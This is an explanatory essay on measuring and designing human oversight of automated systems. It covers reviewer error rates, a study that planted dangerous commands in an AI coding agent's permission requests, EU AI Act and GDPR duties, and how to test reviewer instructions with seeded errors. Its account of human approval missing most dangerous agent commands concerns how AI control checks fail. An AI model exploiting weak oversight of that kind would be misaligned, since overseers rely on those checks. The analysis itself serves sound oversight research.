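Like the bank's override rate, that figure doesn't show how good the review is. If 30 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but lets about 29 of the dangerous ones through. If only five are dangerous, a user who approves 97% refuses at least 25 harmless ones.

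The approval rate also excludes actions that users are never asked to approve. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users refuse 3% of requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Anthropic infers that they examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design.

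Tests with deliberately planted errors provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, which it now offers in place of most requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

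The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition probably makes people less attentive, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. All of them worked in a test environment without their own code at risk, so developers protecting a real project might catch more. The study also comes from a company explaining why it replaced human approval with its own product.

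Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands in this study, so comparing 13.6% with 89% leaves out wrongful overrides. If dangerous commands are rare, nearly all refusals by human users are of harmless commands, so their 3% refusal rate is a rough estimate of their wrongful override rate. With a detection rate of 13.6% and a wrongful override rate of 3%, human review would reduce total errors only if more than about 18% of commands were dangerous.

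A simple count of errors is misleading because deleting a company's database does far more harm than refusing a safe command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, asking such users for approval is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous command matters more than avoiding about 220 unnecessary refusals. This could easily be true for commands that affect a live database and false for commands that rename a scratch file. The calculation is rough because it combines the testers' detection rate with ordinary users' refusals, and some users refuse commands for reasons other than danger.

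The testers' low detection rate doesn't show whether better instructions would have helped, because Anthropic didn't vary what it told them to look for.

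## Designing and testing instructions for an oversight role

Under the AI Act, organisations in the European Union that use AI to rank job applicants or assess borrowers will soon have to assign capable people to oversee it. The Act sets detailed requirements for these and other "high-risk" systems.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the Act affect what reviewers need to know and what they may do:

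- Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply instructions for use. These have to cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the measures for human oversight.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to monitor, interpret and override it, according to the European Commission's summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*. The provider also has to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.
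- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. *Article 14*, an unofficial copy of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I).

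Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law permits them with safeguards, or the person has consented.

Having an employee sign off on each decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's choice depends decisively on it. This applies even if someone at the bank has the power to decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that an organisation could meet the Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

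### What the law leaves open

None of these articles prescribes the wording of a reviewer's instructions or sets a maximum rate of missed errors or wrongful overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 doesn't explain how a provider should make people aware of automation bias, so providers might simply add a notice about it. They argue that a notice would not be enough because the article also requires oversight to be effective, but courts will have to decide whether that is right.

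The Act also places the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on the provider, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier think that deployers should share the duty and that Article 26 allows this interpretation.

Article 14 mentions only the tendency to rely too much on a system. This could encourage providers to push reviewers towards overriding it, while the harm from wrongful overrides falls on the deployer and the people affected. A provider that wanted to be safe might write something like the "Be more suspicious" instruction that increased the bank's total errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred some human error to handing decisions over to machines. That aim is coherent, but borrowers are still harmed when nervous reviewers reverse correct approvals.

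The law doesn't determine the reference answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers its hiring software fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so the list fails the provider's test. These numbers are too small to show much, since choosing one more woman would make the rates equal. The employer may still consider the list fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context. A recruiter who accepts the list has therefore missed an error by the provider's standard, but not necessarily by the employer's or the law's.

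Proving a violation would also be hard, because one can rarely tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what reviewers had read and how quickly they decided. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require something so expensive.

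*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is a TechDispatch report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It calls for standard measures of how well oversight works but doesn't propose any. It is more specific about training, recommending that reviewers see examples of the system's failures and learn how to respond to them. Reviewers should also know whether to watch mainly for false positives or false negatives, and have criteria for cases without a clear right answer. The report offers practical advice and expressly does not interpret the law.

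### Whether to prove oversight before using the system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can correct algorithms' mistakes. He found this expectation in the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies he examined, but according to him, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't do this reliably. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift the blame onto the employees who review the output.

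Green would still let governments use algorithms with human review, but an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, but it could still collect the evidence before using an algorithm.

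The best reply to Green is that some reviewers avoid many of an algorithm's errors, as did the child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who had independent information and the authority to depart from the score. But most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. People's ability to oversee an algorithm evidently depends on the work and the conditions, so a general claim that they can't do it is too broad.

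This reply weakens Green's premise but not his remedy. If oversight works in some offices and fails in others, an organisation needs evidence about its own oversight. A trial before deployment can provide only part of that evidence, because reviewers may be much more attentive in their first week than after six months. Waiting for proof also prolongs avoidable mistakes if the people who now decide without an algorithm would make fewer with one.

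### When reviewers misunderstand the task

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which people designed an oversight tool after trying the work themselves. The 12 participants had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had awarded to student answers in two exercises, with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

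Most of them started by regrading every answer and comparing their points with the AI system's. All four groups later called this inefficient. One participant knew the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because of how the answers looked.

The participants then considered checking only some answers, but disagreed about which ones. Some suggested answers with no points or full points, others looked for students who had narrowly failed, and a few wanted the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. In one group, a participant looked for points the system had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away. Another member thought only overly strict grading hurt students. Nobody had told the participants which error was worse, so they decided for themselves.

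Two groups designed a screen without a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that users would not feel obliged to grade everything. This might make the work more tolerable, but it would also make errors harder to measure, because the employer couldn't tell whether a reviewer had accepted an answer or never read it.

The workshops run by Faas and colleagues show how experienced people can read the same instruction and set out to do different jobs. The researchers didn't count errors, so the workshops can't show that a clearer role leads to better decisions.

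An organisation can look for gaps in an oversight role before it writes the instructions. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting the role, including the system's known failures, the reviewer's authority, and the rules for deciding when to intervene. When they tried it on a hiring example, they noticed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the checking to the other. They tested the template on only four cases and did not measure whether it reduced errors.

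### A sample instruction

The instruction below is for a recruiter who reviews software scores for the marketing post. "Experiment" means researchers tested something close to the sentence, though not necessarily with people reviewing an algorithm. "Inferred" means the sentence follows from a theory or a related finding. "Untested" means there is no good evidence yet that the sentence reduces errors.

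| Sentence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | | |
| "Look for applicants whose scores are wrong. You do not need to score everyone again." | Inferred | Participants in the grading workshops misunderstood their task |
| **Criteria** | | |
| "Invite applicants who have a master's degree and have led a team for at least three years." | Experiment | Rules led to fewer errors than a standard when people labelled building entrances |
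| "An Austrian Magister counts as a master's degree, as in the sample CV below." | Experiment | Pictures and examples helped people in labelling and similar tasks |
| "If a degree is not on our list, decide whether the course was equivalent." | Inferred | A strict rule can give the wrong answer in unusual cases |
| **System limits** | | |
| "The software often scores applicants with older or foreign degrees too low." | Inferred | It tells recruiters where to look, but experiments tested only vaguer descriptions |
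| "About 10 in 100 scores are wrong. Rejecting a good applicant is as bad as inviting a weak one." | Inferred | The best level of suspicion depends on both facts |
| **Checking steps** | | |
| "Open the education page of every applicant, including those with low scores." | Untested | A general request to check led people to open more pages but not to choose better applicants |
| "If the degree is older or foreign, record your own view before you uncover the score." | Inferred | Judging first reduced missed errors, but nobody has tested it on selected cases only |
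| **Authority to override** | | |
| "You can accept or override a score with one click." | Experiment | People made fewer overrides, both right and wrong, when a correction took extra work |
| "You do not need permission, and we will not count overrides against you." | Untested | No experiment compared reviewers with and without this assurance |
| "Each week we will ask you to explain a few decisions, including some where you accepted the score." | Untested | No experiment tested reasons for a random sample of decisions |

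Only one of the three sentences marked "Experiment" draws on a study in which people reviewed suggested answers. That sentence may not be an improvement, because making overrides easier also makes wrongful overrides more common. The employer therefore has to test the instruction as a whole, even if each sentence looks sensible.

### Testing the instruction step by step

The employer could compare the sample instruction with the one its recruiters already use:

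1. Decide the reference answers. People who know the post judge each test case without seeing the software's score or either version of the instruction. If they worked from the new rules, those rules would have an unfair advantage, as they did in the experiment with building entrances.
2. Estimate how often the software is wrong. Experts check a random sample of ordinary scores. If they find errors in 10% of 400 scores, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%.
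3. Add seeded errors. These are known mistakes placed among the cases, and they are especially useful when the software rarely errs.
4. Assign recruiters to a version at random. Both groups should see similar cases and have the same time and targets as in their normal work.
5. Measure the detection rate (h), the wrongful override rate (f) and the time per case.
6. Calculate the final errors with the formula from the section on measurement, using the software's error rate in ordinary work.
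7. Revise the instruction and test it on new cases. Repeat the test whenever the provider changes the software or the employer starts recruiting for a different kind of post.

It matters which error rate the employer uses in the sixth step. In this invented example, the employer has added seeded errors until 20% of the test scores are wrong, compared with 10% in ordinary work:

| | Current instruction | New instruction |
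|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (h) | 50% | 65% |
| Wrongful override rate (f) | 5% | 6% |
| Final errors per 1,000 test cases | 140 | 118 |
| Final errors per 1,000 ordinary cases | 95 | 89 |

The new instruction prevents 22 errors per 1,000 cases in the test, but would prevent only six in ordinary work. If it adds 30 seconds per case, recruiters will spend over eight extra hours on 1,000 applicants, or about 83 minutes for each error they avoid. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does.

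### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in h from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong outputs it needs for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₂ − h₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With h₁ = 0.50 and h₂ = 0.65, the result is about 167. If the software errs in 10% of cases, recruiters would have to review about 1,670 ordinary cases with each version, or 3,340 in total.

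This calculation assumes that all judgements are independent, but one person's judgements rarely are. A recruiter who misses one Magister will probably miss the next. To allow for this, the employer should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each recruiter sees and ρ is the correlation between one recruiter's judgements. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, each version needs about 485 wrong outputs and 25 recruiters. The recruiters should also see many different wrong outputs, because having 25 people judge the same 20 would reveal little about others.

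Few employers have 50 recruiters to spare. A provider could run the test with several of its customers, although their recruiters may work under different conditions.

A test large enough to measure h may still be too small to measure f. If 10% of scores are wrong, raising h by 15 percentage points prevents 15 missed errors per 1,000 cases. A 1.7-point rise in f would cancel that gain, because there are nine correct scores for every wrong one.

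The 1,670 cases for each version include about 1,500 correct scores. If f is normally 5%, this sample is large enough to reliably detect a rise of about 2.5 percentage points, but not one of 1.7. Detecting the smaller rise would require about 3,100 correct scores per version, or roughly 3,450 ordinary cases, even if all judgements were independent. An employer that chose its sample size using h alone could therefore adopt an instruction that increases the total number of errors.

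### Why seeded errors help and how they distort behaviour

Seeded errors are already established in security screening. Threat Image Projection, which TechDispatch recommends as a model, shows fictional threats at unpredictable moments to people who screen X-ray images. Screeners learn immediately whether they missed one. This gives them regular practice in finding threats that may almost never appear in real bags.

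Seeding errors helps in a test of instructions mainly because the employer knows the right answer and needs far fewer cases. If the software errs in only 1% of cases, the employer would need 16,700 ordinary cases for each version of the instructions to get 167 wrong outputs. With seeding, it could get the same number by using 3,100 correct scores, the 31 or so natural errors that would come with them, and 136 seeded errors.

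But errors would then make up about 5% of the cases, five times the usual share. Recruiters who noticed this could become more suspicious, which would raise both h and f. The measured rates would then not describe their ordinary work, even if the employer used the real error rate in the formula. To check for this, the employer could give one group of recruiters a batch with few seeded errors and another group a batch with many, and compare f between the groups.

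Seeded errors can also be too easy to catch. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught far more of the errors that looked like typing mistakes than of the errors that required understanding the rules. An employer that seeded only typing mistakes would greatly overestimate how well its recruiters catch errors. It could use real errors from the past instead, but these would include only the kinds that somebody noticed.

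Recruiters may also learn to recognise the seeded cases, for example if the same invented applicant keeps appearing. They might then look for test cases and pay less attention to real ones. Telling them immediately which errors they missed makes the seeded cases easier to recognise, and it also trains them during the test. If the employer wants to measure the effect of the wording alone, it should give this feedback only after the test.

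Finally, a seeded error must not harm anyone. If the employer tests a recruiter by lowering a real applicant's score and the recruiter accepts the lowered score, someone has to restore the applicant before the rejection goes out. Using old applications or realistic invented ones avoids this risk.

### What better wording cannot repair

Instructions cannot help if employers give reviewers too little time to follow them. If the checks take four minutes per applicant and a recruiter has to review 30 applicants an hour, she has only half the time she needs. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting a system's output.

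Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, automatically calculated how much welfare recipients supposedly owed the state. According to TechDispatch, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. An instruction to check carefully would have conflicted with what management rewarded.

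Instructions can't replace missing evidence either. According to Gaube and colleagues, reviewers can detect a problem only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. The sentence about older degrees can help a recruiter notice and interpret the word "Magister", but only if the dashboard displays it. Reviewers who see only what the algorithm used, as Sele and Chugunova's participants did, need an independent source of information, such as the full CV or a telephone.

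A promise that overrides carry no penalty does not help if reviewers have reason to doubt it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but TechDispatch reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

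An employer can create the same fear without prohibiting anything. If it investigates only overrides, its recruiters will learn to avoid them, regardless of what it promises in their instructions.

Some problems are the responsibility of the software's developers. TechDispatch argues that human review can't make an unreliable or unlawful system acceptable, and that organisations should reject such systems outright. It is often better to fix even ordinary faults in the software itself. If the software misreads every Magister, a developer may be able to fix it once, whereas an instruction requires every recruiter to watch for the mistake in every batch of applicants.
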